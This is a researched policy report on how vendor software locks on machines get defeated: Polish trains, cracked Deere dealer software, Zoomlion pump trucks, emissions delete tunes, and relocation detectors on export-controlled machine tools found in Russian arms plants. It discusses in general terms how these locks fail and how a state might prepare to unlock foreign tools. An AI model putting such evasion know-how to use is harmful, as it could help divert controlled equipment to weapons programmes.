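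The copyright dispute is about decompiling, or turning a program's machine code back into something a person can read. In case C-13/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that keeps an application from working properly. Newag objects that neither the hackers, SPS nor the railway lawfully held the software. Its suit adds that the hackers changed only a stored value. On this argument, they corrected no error, so they did not need to decompile anything and the ruling does not protect them.

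The second argument is hard to accept because the team had to read the program to know which value to change. Accepting it would also mean holding the team's caution about certification against them. The first argument may be stronger, because it depends on what rights the railway acquired when it bought the trains.

Official inquiries have moved far more slowly than the hackers did. SPS complained to the competition office in 2022, but Newag says the office declined to open a case that year because it regarded the dispute as a civil matter. The office was investigating by December 2023, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*. SPS also alerted the national emergency team on 5 December 2022. Olszewski (2025), a state secretary at the digital ministry, lists later meetings with the anti-corruption bureau that month, the Internal Security Agency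 in January 2023 and, behind closed doors, the government's cybersecurity council in May.

Bilewicz (2024), then acting National Prosecutor, told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had caused the users of several dozen Newag trains financial losses by misleading them. In March 2024 the anti-corruption bureau (CBA) began to audit a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. By the end of that year there were six official investigations, two of them criminal, according to 38C3. The infrastructure ministry said in May 2025 that the Kraków investigation was still open. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public report of charges in Kraków or of a judgment in either of Newag's suits.

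Repairers and researchers worry about being sued for copyright infringement, though a state would not. Some who have opened other locks may have kept quiet for that reason, which would leave the public record of successful unlocking incomplete.

### A small team and a weak lock

Three people with no documentation and no help from the maker needed about two months to defeat the lock, so secrecy alone does not protect a vendor lock for years. But this lock had little other protection. BadCyber's account mentions no encryption of the program and no protection for the stored values, and the error in the date test suggests hurried work. Whoever designed the lock probably expected mechanics and electricians, who would look for a broken part and then send the train back to Newag.

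The secrecy did delay SPS, whose staff spent weeks looking for a mechanical fault before anyone thought of a lock. A government whose toolmaker had just announced a shut-off would not lose those weeks.

The team found the values that mattered by comparing working trains with disabled ones. If a toolmaker disabled every machine in a country on the same day, engineers there would have nothing to compare the disabled machines with unless they had copied the controllers' memory beforehand. A government planning a breakout could make those copies while its tools were still running.

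## Market and court records: tractors, construction machines and trucks

The hackers in Poland worked for a handful of railways. Unlocking becomes a trade when a manufacturer puts the same lock on hundreds of thousands of machines, because whoever breaks it can sell the result to people who know nothing about software. The invoices, lawsuits and fines below show how fast repeat unlocks can be once a method is on sale.

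### Deere's program for dealers and its copies

Deere sold farmers Customer Service ADVISOR, a reduced version of its repair program. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of the FTC's complaint, it could not reprogram controllers, gave incomplete access to diagnostics and lacked Deere's troubleshooting database. Farmers who had to call a dealer complained about the wait as well as the bill. Jared Wilson, a Missouri corn and soybean farmer, told NBC News that a Deere dealership had kept his fertiliser spreader for 28 days in 2019, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*.

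In March 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that some American farmers were using pirated copies of Deere's dealer software. The copies, cracked by people in Eastern Europe, were traded on paid, invitation-only forums. With a working copy, a farmer or an independent mechanic could do much of what a dealer's technician did.

Deere had already written a program that communicates with its controllers and installed it at every dealership. Whoever made those copies only had to obtain the program and defeat the check that tied it to a dealer, rather than work out how the controllers communicate and write their own. The check was local, because it ran on a laptop in the attacker's hands. The program was a withheld function, and it leaked because too many people had it.

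Copied programs become outdated, however, because each new controller model needs its own payload files. A farmer with a 2017 copy would have had to find newer files to work on a newer tractor. Nobody has published a count of the copies or of the machines repaired with them. The price of a copy is also a poor guide to the cost per tractor, since a whole neighbourhood can use one copy.

The complaint alleges that only Deere had the information needed to develop a fully functional tool. This claim helped the FTC's monopoly case, but the market partly supports it. Bosch and the other makers of rival tools had a strong commercial reason to add reprogramming and had not done so, though they may have feared a lawsuit or thought the sales too small to justify the work. Farmers could still get the function in stolen copies of Deere's software.

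### What American copyright law allows

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people in the United States from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including tractor software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. In 2015 the Librarian exempted owners of cars, trucks and farm vehicles who bypass locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles. The 2018 exemption no longer required owners to do the work themselves. In 2021 the Librarian added the repair of medical devices, including hospital scanners. Scanner makers have sued independent service companies for bypassing access controls.

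These exemptions cover the act of bypassing a lock, but they do not lift the separate ban on selling tools for that purpose. A farmer could therefore lawfully bypass a lock, but nobody could lawfully sell him a tool to do it. Other laws, including emissions rules, still apply.

This half-legal position helps explain why the trade in Deere software is poorly documented. A farmer who repaired his own tractor had little to fear and could talk to reporters, but the software's suppliers had good reason not to disclose their prices, their customers or how long the original work had taken.

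### Two settlements in four months

Farmers brought a class action against Deere in 2022. The FTC sued the company in January 2025, and five states eventually joined the suit. The FTC's case concerned "restricted repairs", which involve reprogramming or recalibration and so require the full version of Deere's repair software.

Deere argued that its dealers carried out these repairs, so it could not be monopolising them. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston refused to end the case on that ground, reasoning that Deere decided who got the program and therefore who could compete. He also accepted that a farmer who knew of the restriction when buying a tractor might not foresee what it would cost over the machine's life. The complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

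The class action settled first, in April 2026. Deere agreed to pay $99 million, with no finding of wrongdoing, and to make digital repair tools available for ten years. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) puts the class at more than 200,000 farmers. The fund is for those who have paid Deere or its dealers to repair large equipment since 10 January 2018.

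Critics thought the farmers had settled for too little. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* quotes an analysis by farm-repair campaigner Willie Cade, who calculated that about $79 million would remain after legal fees, or roughly $395 per farmer. He estimated that a typical 500-acre farm pays more than that for one dealer service call. Cade also objected that the claims process relies on records of labour hours that only Deere holds, and that the promise of "fair and reasonable terms" neither caps prices nor matches them to what dealers pay. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection arguing that the deal would stop farmers from challenging Deere together for a generation.

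The FTC's settlement of 8 July 2026 contains no damages for farmers but requires more of Deere. The company must offer owners and independent repairers the equivalent of what its dealers get, including reprogramming, calibration and diagnostics that work offline. The definition of a fair price takes account of what dealers pay and whether owners can afford it. Dealers may not retaliate against people who do their own repairs. Deere must also report on its compliance, and farmers can still sue.

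The agreement also covers future tools, but Deere has to release a new tool to owners only once more than half of its dealer locations in the United States have access to it. Under this wording, Deere might never have to release a tool that it gave to only a minority of dealers.

404 Media considered this a far better deal than the first, and Cade said it gave farmers "real hope". Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that others asked why the government had not gone to trial. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against bringing the suit and said it had interrupted negotiations that might have helped farmers sooner. A trial would have taken longer, but it might have put evidence on the record about how often outsiders were already bypassing the restrictions.

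Neither settlement was final when the parties announced it. Judge Johnston gave the class settlement preliminary approval on 18 May 2026. The FTC order also needed his approval, as Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* noted in July.

The legal route took four years from the farmers' first complaint, and nine from the report about cracked copies. The result is better than a cracked copy because buyers get current software, the files that go with it and whatever Deere develops next. But this route works only if the maker will obey the court. If a foreign toolmaker had just shut off its machines in a state in a breakout, it would be unlikely to hand over service software, whatever that state's laws or courts required.

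Legislatures, meanwhile, are moving to limit the locks that makers may fit. Arnold & Porter counted more than 33 repair bills in the first weeks of January 2026. Some would ban makers from using software to restrict the repair of components, and some would require repair tools to work offline, so that a repair could not depend on the maker's server.

### Construction machines bought on instalments

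Chinese makers of construction machinery have used remote shut-off to collect debts. Zoomlion, a manufacturer in Changsha, sold concrete pump trucks on instalments and fitted them with a monitoring system. If a buyer fell behind on payments, Zoomlion could send a command that stopped the truck from pumping. Deere equipment that Russian troops had stolen in Ukraine was later shut off in much the same way.

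Xu Qiang disabled the remote monitoring system on only a handful of trucks for paying customers, but the Supreme People's Court made his conviction one of its guiding cases, which Chinese judges are supposed to follow in similar disputes. According to the court's *SPC releases guiding cases on cyber crimes* (2018), the case, number 103, established that a company's remote monitoring system counts as a computer information system, and that anyone who damages it so that it no longer works properly commits a crime.

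The court had little reason to issue such guidance for an isolated offence, which suggests that Xu was not the only person offering this service, though not how many others there were. An idle pump truck earns nothing while its instalments keep falling due, so a buyer in arrears would pay a good deal to get it working again. The fee an unlocker can charge depends more on how much the buyer will pay than on how hard the job is.

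Zoomlion's lock depended on a command sent to the truck, which whoever held the truck could block by cutting the connection. If Zoomlion had designed its trucks to stop unless head office renewed their permission, customers who paid on time would have lost the use of their trucks whenever the mobile network failed. Zoomlion may have avoided this design because it would have hurt pump sales.

The case also suggests that a law against unlocking is a poor guide to a government's own conduct, because a state can imprison people for unlocking domestic manufacturers' machines and still order its engineers to unlock foreign ones.

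### Half a million pickup trucks

The largest count of unlocked machines comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Modern diesel trucks have filters, catalysts and valves that clean the exhaust, and the engine controller reports faults if an owner removes them. Companies therefore sell software files called "delete tunes", which reprogram the controller so that the truck runs without the equipment and shows no warning light. The Clean Air Act prohibits this. Some owners do it to avoid the cost of maintaining the equipment, others to get more power or better fuel economy.

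EPA enforcement staff estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that people had removed the emissions controls from 557,478 heavier pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of the trucks in this class that were built with them. Buyers lived in all 50 states and in about 83% of counties. DieselNet, a trade reference site, believes this was the first attempt in any country to measure how widespread such tampering is.

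The agency based its figure on sales records for 45 product lines from 28 manufacturers, and assumed that every delete tune sold meant one altered truck. The records contained 352,109 sales. For products whose makers had supplied no figures, staff had records from only some distributors. They assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many other shops sold it. More than a third of the total depends on that assumption.

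Treating each sale as one truck is reasonable because the manufacturers of the tunes, which defeat vendor locks, also lock their own software to make sure that every customer pays. A buyer typically has to supply the truck's identification number to unlock the tune, which then works on only one vehicle at a time. If buyers cracked this second lock, or moved a tune from one truck to the next, the true number of altered trucks is higher than the agency's figure.

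The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, as well as trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. The agency said it was describing what its investigators had seen, not how common tampering was nationally. EPA (2023) later gave a figure of up to 40% of all diesel trucks, which covers more types of vehicle and includes partial tampering, but that was one enforcement official's estimate and far less careful than the one based on sales.

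The breakdown by type of equipment shows how the trade kept up with new designs.

| Emissions controls on the truck | Model years | Estimated trucks altered |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and an oxidation catalyst | 2003–2006 | 72,904 |
| The same, with a particulate filter | 2008–2010 | 129,555 |
| The same, with a filter and a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides | 2007–2012 | 150,954 |
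| The same, with a filter and a catalyst that uses urea | 2010 onwards | 204,066 |

Owners kept removing equipment as manufacturers added it. The newest group is also the largest, although this may be because more of those trucks were on the road. Many tunes work with only one group of engines, so the people who wrote them often had to do new work for a new design, and they evidently found it worthwhile each time.

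In the few years up to late 2020, the agency resolved more than 70 civil cases involving more than a million defeat devices, its name for any part or software that disables emissions controls. The law then allowed a penalty of up to $4,819 per device. Sellers have to charge customers enough to cover the risk of such a fine, so the retail price of a tune overstates the cost of unlocking another truck. That cost is close to nothing for the seller, who only has to issue a file for one more identification number.

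The same business exists in China on at least a small scale. In April 2025, inspectors from Nanjing's environment bureau found a plug-in device in a diesel van that interfered with the signal for injecting urea into the exhaust. The van's owner, a computer shop that mainly rented out vehicles, had fitted the device during a repair in 2022, and a logistics company had been driving the van since July 2023.

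A device like this acts on the signals in the vehicle and can leave the controller's program unchanged. Signed firmware would not stop it, because the signature does not cover those signals. A maker can also protect the signals by having sensors and controllers authenticate each other, but then every sensor needs a key too.

### Why the market favours easy locks

The half a million altered trucks represent at most a few dozen first breaks of a software lock, and the rest were repeats. The agency knew of 57 product lines in all, including those without sales data, and some of their makers may have copied from others. Failures are missing from these records too, since a company that gave up on an engine controller would have had no tune to sell and no invoices to hand over.

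Simple arithmetic determines which locks get as far as the market. Take the first break *F*, the repeat cost *r* and the number of machines *n* from before, and suppose an unlocker charges a price *p* for each machine. The business covers its costs only if

*n* × *p* ≥ *F* + (*n* − 1) × *r*.

The amount an unlocker can spend on the first break depends heavily on *n*, as two invented examples show. With 100,000 trucks at $500 each and a negligible repeat cost, an unlocker could spend up to $50 million without losing money. With 200 specialised machines at $10,000 each, the limit is $2 million. A lock that costs more than the limit to break stays unbroken, or at least nobody sells the unlock. Commercial records therefore contain many locks that were cheap to break relative to the number of machines they protected.

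The same inequality gives a rough upper limit on the cost of a first break when someone has sold the result as a business, because the sellers presumably did not work at a loss for ten years. The limit is too loose to be of much use, since a tune that brought in $50 million might have cost $40 million to develop, or one gifted mechanic might have developed it in a winter.

The inequality does not apply to a government, which does not need to recover its costs from customers and might value a fleet of working lithography tools at many billions of dollars. The lack of a market in unlocked lithography tools is therefore only weak evidence that they are hard to unlock. There are few of them, their owners have until now wanted the maker's help, and nobody could have made a living from unlocking them.

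The truck data do not show how long it took to break each controller's lock for the first time. About half of the altered trucks were no more than three years old when their owners had the controls removed, so a tune for them must have been on sale by then. But the lock may be older than the truck, since a pickup built in 2015 may have an engine and controller introduced in 2011, and a tune written in 2013 might already fit it when it was sold. The agency also calculated ages from the average model year of each group of trucks, which makes the figure less precise. Measuring the time to the first break would require the date each controller design went on sale and the date of the first tune that worked on it, and the agency published neither.

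Deleting emissions controls also tolerates more error than most kinds of unlocking. The owner wants the truck to do less than its maker intended, so the tune only has to keep the controller from reacting to the change, and the truck is still usable if its engine runs a little rough. Like these trucks, Zoomlion's pump trucks already had everything they needed to work, and they could pump normally once the stop command no longer had any effect.

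The Deere software is a closer parallel to a toolmaker's withheld service, and outsiders succeeded by copying it. Deere could hardly have prevented this, since hundreds of independent businesses needed the program every working day. If a toolmaker kept its service software on its own engineers' computers and brought those computers home at the start of a crisis, a thief would have far fewer chances to copy it.

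## Relocation detectors on machine tools: rules and designs

Builders of precision machine tools can guard their unlock codes more easily than Deere could guard its repair program, because an honest owner needs a code only after a machine has been moved. They fit relocation detectors mainly for export control, and public documents from Japan and Taiwan describe in some detail how the detectors should work.

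### Why governments restrict machine tools

An ordinary milling machine moves its cutting tool along three straight axes. A five-axis machine also tilts or turns the tool or the workpiece during the cut, so it can make curved parts such as turbine blades without an operator having to reclamp them at a new angle. Weapons programmes also seek such machines. Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008) points out that high-end machining centres can make components for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

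Japan puts precise machine tools on the nuclear part of its export list, which also covers uranium, heavy water and reactor graphite. Whether a machine needs a licence depends partly on its positioning accuracy, which is how close a moving part comes to the position the controller commanded. Exporters declare this figure themselves, under rules that Japan's economy ministry, METI, issued in 2016, and some have allegedly falsified it. In 2008 the authorities raided Horkos, a company in Hiroshima Prefecture, on suspicion of passing off machining centres as a lower grade that needed no licence.

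An export licence covers the first buyer, but a machine tool can work for decades and change hands several times. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, an editorial in the trade magazine American Machinist, Vernyi imagines a dealer acting for a client in Iran who offers a manufacturer in Eastern Europe 25% over the price of its new machine, no questions asked. The builder would know nothing about the sale. If the machine needed a code from the builder to restart after being moved, the client would be unable to use it.

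Vernyi's real example fits the argument less well. Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring devices, was fined about $350,000 in 2007 for breaking export controls, and four of its former executives received prison sentences. A detector cannot stop a manufacturer that breaks export controls itself, as Mitutoyo did and Horkos allegedly did, because the manufacturer issues the codes.

A detector also does not register what a machine is making. Makers control where a machine is because they have no practical way to control what it cuts. In a second editorial, *Machine Tools as WMDs*, Vernyi discusses reports that Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had offered buyers machining files for parts of a nuclear weapon. Vernyi takes the reports as a reason to fit more detectors, since the files are useless without an accurate machine. But a file is far easier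 to move than a machine, and a workshop could use one to cut the part on a machine that had never left its approved location.

### The first detectors

Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting detectors in 2001 to machines it exported to Asian countries, and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. A month earlier, METI had written to exporters in *On Implementing Strict Export Controls* (2007), praising the machine-tool builders that were starting to install detectors but not requiring others to do so. The UN Security Council had just imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, Japan had seen a run of suspected export offences, and METI had inspected companies 116 times in the previous year.

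In December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak, one of the largest builders, announced that it was fitting detectors to every machine it made. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007) included Mazak's claim to be the first to use the technology against export violations, although Citizen had been doing so for six years. Brian Papke, who ran Mazak's American subsidiary, accepted that some customers might not want such a machine, or might think that the detector lowered its resale value. It probably does, since it lets the builder veto where the next owner can use the machine.

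### From movement to unlock code

Movers disconnect a machine before they lift it, so a sensor that ran only on factory power would miss the move. The *Functional Specification for Relocation Detection Systems* (2024), the fullest public description of how to deal with this, offers Taiwanese builders two designs and lists the Precision Machinery Research and Development Center, a research institute in Taichung, as a contact for both. The design with a sensor uses a backup power supply to keep recording while the machine is off, and stores 30 days of acceleration, tilt and altitude data. Other builders have combined motion sensors with satellite positioning, which works poorly inside many factories.

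When the machine is moved farther than a set limit, the sensor signals the controller's software, which blocks the machine. The software can freeze the whole operating screen or only "Cycle Start", the button that begins a machining program. The check runs locally, so the maker needs no connection to the machine at this stage.

Under the Taiwanese specification, a service engineer from the builder or its agent next connects a laptop to the controller and the internet to establish where the machine now is. A reviewer at the builder in Taiwan logs in to the laptop remotely and compares the laptop's position on a map with the machine's recorded location and the distance the machine has travelled. If these agree, the reviewer unlocks the machine and records the new site as its proper location.

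Haas reviews owners' photographs instead of requiring such a visit, but its local distributor must first open a work order. Haas can also supply a code that turns the motion sensor off for five days, presumably so that an owner can make an approved move without setting off the alarm.

Mazak's unlock code changes with every move, so a buyer can't reuse the previous owner's. Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* offers passwords, repair advice and quotations for spare parts to owners who register a change of site or ownership. An owner who hides a move therefore risks losing support as well as the use of the machine, and the support may be worth more than the password to someone who wants to keep the machine accurate.

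### A check by phone or a sensor in the machine

The specification appeared in December 2024, ten months after Taiwan banned the export of 77 machine-tool items to Russia and Belarus, according to Thomson Reuters' *Taiwan export control scope expansion of machine tools to Russia and Belarus* (2024). Exporters who send controlled goods to restricted destinations face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, according to a February 2024 briefing for the Taiwanese industry. Builders therefore had a strong reason to want proof that they had tried to track their machines.

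The cheaper of the two designs has no motion sensor. Three to six months after a machine leaves the factory, its controller displays a warning with a QR code. The customer scans the code with a phone, logs in to the builder's website and fills in a form. The website checks the phone's location and, if it is acceptable, issues an unlock number. The machine locks unless someone enters that number into the controller within seven days.

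This check locates a phone, which may be nowhere near the machine. The specification notes this problem and requires an employee of the builder, or of a firm the builder trusts, to go to the machine, confirm that it is in the right place and enter the number in person. The software mainly ensures that this visit happens, because the machine stops if nobody comes.

The specification gives a time only for the first check, but a single check would be of little use because the owner could move the machine the next day. If the controller repeated the check every six months, someone who moved a machine right after one check could run it at the new site for six months, plus another week after the warning appeared. More frequent checks would shorten that period but require more visits. A builder with 1,000 machines abroad would have to arrange 2,000 visits a year at six-month intervals and 4,000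 at three-month intervals.

With the sensor, the builder learns sooner that a machine has been moved and sends someone only when that happens. The sensor requires extra hardware on every machine and a backup power supply that can last through a long sea voyage, and it may raise false alarms. It is also a separate part that the holder can study or interfere with.

Both designs rely on the honesty of the person who visits. If the engineer carrying the laptop works for a local agent who is complicit in the diversion, the laptop's position is no better evidence than the phone's. Builders with their own service staff in a country can supervise those staff, but small builders usually depend on agents.

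The two designs would also behave very differently in a shut-off. A motion sensor triggers only if the machine is moved, so it could not stop a state from misusing lithography tools in the plants where they already stand. The periodic-check design stops a machine unless its builder keeps approving it, and needs no data connection to the machine. If the builder stopped issuing numbers, every machine would lock within about six months, at least until someone altered the timer in its controller.

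### Japan's rules of 2009 and 2010

Japanese exporters of machine tools on the nuclear list have to submit a signed promise from the end user, including a promise not to move the machine without the exporter's prior consent. Even a company that only wanted to move a machine to its own factory across town needed consent.

METI's notice of 20 November 2009 relaxed this requirement for machines with a relocation detector. Users no longer needed prior consent to move a machine within the same country, provided that neither its ownership nor the right to use it changed hands. Exports and resales still needed consent.

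In return, the builder had to confirm three things in writing.

- The detector would reliably notice any move off the floor where the machine first stood, including a move to another storey of the same building, and would make the machine unusable.
- The builder would control the passwords and give them to nobody else without the exporter's approval.
- Whenever a user asked for a password, the builder would immediately seek the exporter's consent.

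The exporter promised to check at that point whether the user had broken the rest of the agreement. The ministry had in effect kept the consent requirement but moved the decision from before the relocation to before the restart, when a user who had lied would be left with a machine that didn't work. The old rule had relied on the user remembering and choosing to ask.

A notice of October 2010 replaced the first one and kept its conditions. It extended the concession from a single entry to the whole export-list item that contains machine tools, and changed the wording from "machine tools" to "goods".

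METI asked for a guarantee that the detector would detect a move, but set no standard for resistance to tampering. The notices do not require an independent test, signed firmware or any protection of the controller. A detector that registered every move would have met every condition, even if a good engineer could remove it in an afternoon. This may have been a reasonable choice for a rule meant to spare honest companies some paperwork, but a builder's compliance with the notices is not evidence that its lock would withstand a determined owner.

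### The condition for stock sales and the protest of 2015

In March 2014 METI began allowing stock sales to a group of destinations that included China, India and much of South-East Asia only if the machines had relocation detectors. Previously, fitting a detector had been a way for exporters to earn a concession. In a stock sale, a builder ships machines to a dealer abroad, who keeps them until customers appear. The exporter does not know the final user when the machine leaves Japan, so the dealer has to be trusted to keep the promises made to METI.

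The terms are known from an industry protest. In February 2015 a machine-tool subcommittee at CISTEC, a Japanese association for companies that deal with export controls, sent METI *On Reviewing the Tightened Rules on Stock Sales to South-East Asia*. The subcommittee welcomed the rule for China and India, where builders could now make stock sales. It objected to the rule in countries where builders had previously made such sales without detectors, and asked METI to exempt seven places that it said had no part in developing nuclear weapons: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam.

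Companies complained first about cost, replying in a CISTEC survey that a small lathe with a detector could no longer compete on price at all. The letter includes no figures, and the companies had an incentive to exaggerate, but a detector could plausibly make small lathes less competitive. It costs roughly the same on a small machine as on a large one, so it raises the price of a cheap lathe by a much larger percentage. The subcommittee added that Japanese builders already had heavier obligations after export than their American and European rivals.

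The second complaint was about who could enter the passwords. METI had restricted this to certain people, so companies without a service network in the region had to send staff from Japan for each unlock. In their 2024 specification, Taiwanese engineers later reached much the same conclusion as METI, that the builder must trust whoever enters the code.

The companies also thought the condition unfair to honest dealers. According to the letter, METI had justified it by saying that dealers kept breaking their promises on stock machines. The subcommittee did not dispute this, but argued that METI should punish the dealers responsible and leave the others alone. That would work only if METI usually found out about breaches, and a dealer who quietly resells a machine may go undetected for years. A detector at least gives the new owner a reason to contact the builder.

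### What a stopped machine costs an honest owner

These locks also burden owners who have broken no rule. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (January 2014) reported on the owner of a Mori Seiki milling machine. Satellite and motion sensors shut the machine down if the owner moved it at all, and getting permission to restart it could take a month. A workshop that wanted to rearrange its floor for a new job had to ask the manufacturer first. METI's conditions required detection only when a machine left its floor, so this lock was more sensitive than they required.

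Vibration can set off a relocation detector even when the machine has not been moved. A sensor sensitive enough to detect every careful move by professional riggers will probably also react to an earthquake or a forklift collision, while one that ignores such shocks may miss a slow, gentle move. JMTBA asks owners to consult their supplier even before evacuating a machine from a disaster, when neither may have much time for a call.

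A commenter in *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, a discussion on Boing Boing's forum, relayed a post from a company with eight machining centres whose supplier had said that unlocking them would take a month. Both stories are second-hand and may come from the same original discussion among machinists. If each of eight machines earns $100 an hour, eight hours a day, losing them for a month of 22 working days costs the company $140,800. A one-business-day review, which is typical at Haas, would reduce the loss to $6,400. Most of the damage to an honest owner therefore comes from waiting for the maker to answer, and makers can shorten that wait without weakening the lock.

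The person who first drew attention to the Mori Seiki case on Twitter thought Boing Boing had exaggerated. In a reply on the site's forum, the commenter said there was no evidence that the company used the lock to make money or enforce loan payments, and that machinists would abandon any builder that tried. The commenter named competitors including Citizen, Mazak and Haas. All three have also fitted movement locks, so owners who wanted to avoid them had fewer alternatives than the commenter implied.

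The same commenter said that Mori Seiki left the lock off machines it built in the United States for American customers. If so, a smuggler might have been better off buying one of those than defeating the lock on a Japanese-built machine. An export lock can keep smugglers from buying a usable machine second-hand only if nearly every comparable machine has one, which is presumably why Mazak allowed no exceptions.

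### The industry's claim that a locked machine is harmless

In October 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC jointly sent METI *Request Concerning Incentives for Relocation Detectors*, which dealt with machines that had been moved, resold or exported in breach of the user's promise. They asked METI to stop treating such cases as breaches if the detector had triggered and the machine could not cut. The exporter would apply for consent in the ordinary way, even though the machine had already been moved, and would not receive corrective guidance from the ministry.

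As proof, the exporter would submit three photographs: one of the whole machine with its control panel in view, one showing that the detector had triggered, and one of the serial number. The associations conceded that machine tools accounted for most breaches of users' promises. They argued that a triggered machine posed no security risk, because it could not cut and so nobody could divert it to weapons work. METI does not seem to have replied publicly.

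The first half of the argument is correct, since a machine that is locked on the day of the photograph is not making centrifuge parts that day. The second half assumes that only the builder can ever bring the machine back into use, and the associations offered no test results or other evidence for this. A photograph cannot show whether the assumption is true, because it records only what the panel displayed at one moment, and the holder keeps the machine for years afterwards.

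Experience with similar locks gives some reason for doubt. The Polish trains had movement locks too, and three outsiders defeated them in about two months. A commenter in the forum discussion of the eight idle machines suggested that a hobbyist whose dealer refused to help could replace the controller and accept a somewhat worse machine. The comment concerned cheap second-hand equipment and may not apply to a five-axis machine, where much of the accuracy depends on how the controller corrects for mechanical errors. But a weapons programme could spend far more than a hobbyist, and it might also want the machine for its spindle and other precision parts.

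METI could accept the proposal without believing the claim behind it. An exporter usually learns that a detector has triggered when the user calls to ask for a code, and a user who calls, sends photographs and waits is probably not running a secret weapons programme. Treating such users leniently would encourage others to come forward. The associations' proposal would not excuse dangerous buyers, because they never call.

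The builders' files are a poor test of the claim because they cover machines whose owners sought the builder's help, but not those whose owners managed without it. A single machine that tripped its detector and later cut metal without a code from its maker would refute the associations' claim. Such a machine is most likely to be found in the arms plants and weapons institutes in Russia and China where restricted machine tools have turned up.

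## Field traces of export-controlled machine tools in China and Russia

Investigators have found well over a thousand foreign machine tools in Russian arms plants, and records of Western machine purchases by China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of these machines runs because someone defeated its relocation detector, and no court case or official statement in Russian, Chinese or Japanese seems to describe this happening.

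This is weaker evidence for the detectors than it sounds, because a machine tool can get into an arms plant without anyone breaking a lock. The builder may never have fitted a lock, or the machine may not have moved since the builder installed it. A dealer or former employee may have supplied the code, or the builder may have issued it because someone lied to them. If none of these happened, someone replaced the controller or defeated the lock. Customs records, contracts and factory videos seldom show which of these happened, and almost never show how long it took.

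### Machines installed before the war

The largest count comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service, which publishes its findings on the War&Sanctions website. According to *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), an article by the Ukrainian research centre StateWatch, the service has identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools in more than 160 Russian weapons plants. The German-Japanese builder DMG Mori made more of them than any other company. Over 80% had probably arrived before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

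The analysts based that share on the dates of videos, leasing contracts and state procurement documents. In a 2017 video from the arms maker Kalashnikov, for example, they recognised Japanese lathes from Okuma and a German machining centre, along with rows of finished firearms. A separate database of Russian import transactions from 2017 to 2021 is consistent with these findings. Germany is the largest European supplier in both sources, with about half of the machines.

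A video shows only that a machine had arrived by the day of filming. A machine that first appears in 2023 footage may have been there for eight years, so the true share of machines that arrived before the invasion could be higher than 80%.

*Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) gives a very different version of the count, in which more than 1,400 machines have reached 170 Russian factories since February 2022, in breach of sanctions. Both versions trace back to Ukrainian services, and StateWatch's investigators also worked on the second. StateWatch's earlier version is more believable because it explains how the analysts dated the machines. If it is right, at most about 280 of the machines arrived after most Western makers had cut off their Russian customers, and only those would normally have needed a way round a lock.

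Before 2022, machine-tool builders sold to Russia openly. By 2013 Russia was the second-largest market for Czech makers of CNC machines and took nearly a fifth of their output, according to VSquare, and a Czech exporter helped to modernise the tank maker Uralvagonzavod. The builder or its dealer would have installed such a machine at the customer's plant and entered any code it needed, so a relocation detector would not have triggered afterwards unless the plant moved the machine.

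More than 1,100 of the machines therefore cannot be used to test a relocation detector. In one respect they are the closest match to lithography tools in a breakout, because they are still where the maker put them but the owner has changed their use.

In January 2026 the intelligence service added details of another 50 pieces of foreign equipment to its published list, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Foreign Machines Powering Russia’s War Industry Despite Sanctions*. The service noted that Russian arms companies often lease machines, which helps to conceal who uses them. It also urged manufacturers to track the location of their products continuously, which suggests it thinks most do not.

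### New lathes by way of China

In 2025 Japan's trade ministry (METI) opened an inquiry after Ukraine warned it that Russian forces were using Japanese machine tools. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, announced the results that August. More than 300 precision machines built by the Japanese lathe maker Tsugami had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, and about 30 had turned up in Russia. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that METI ordered Tsugami to drop the intermediaries and to stop supporting its machines in Russia, because it could not disable them remotely.

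The missing 300 are probably a small part of the trade. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) puts Russian imports of Tsugami machines at $2–3 million a year in 2020 and 2021, more than $50 million in 2023 and, with components, over $62 million in 2024. Almost all the machines were unused. One Moscow distributor, which supplies hundreds of lathes a year, took 88% of the 2024 imports. Its customers include Kometa, which makes homing heads for precision weapons. Some Russian arms plants advertise for Tsugami lathe operators.

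So the lathes work after being moved from China to Russia, and buyers keep ordering more. Vlasiuk says Tsugami cannot disable them remotely, which rules out a remote shut-off but not a relocation detector, since a detector acts locally. But if the lathes had working detectors, each one would have stopped on arrival and needed a code to restart.

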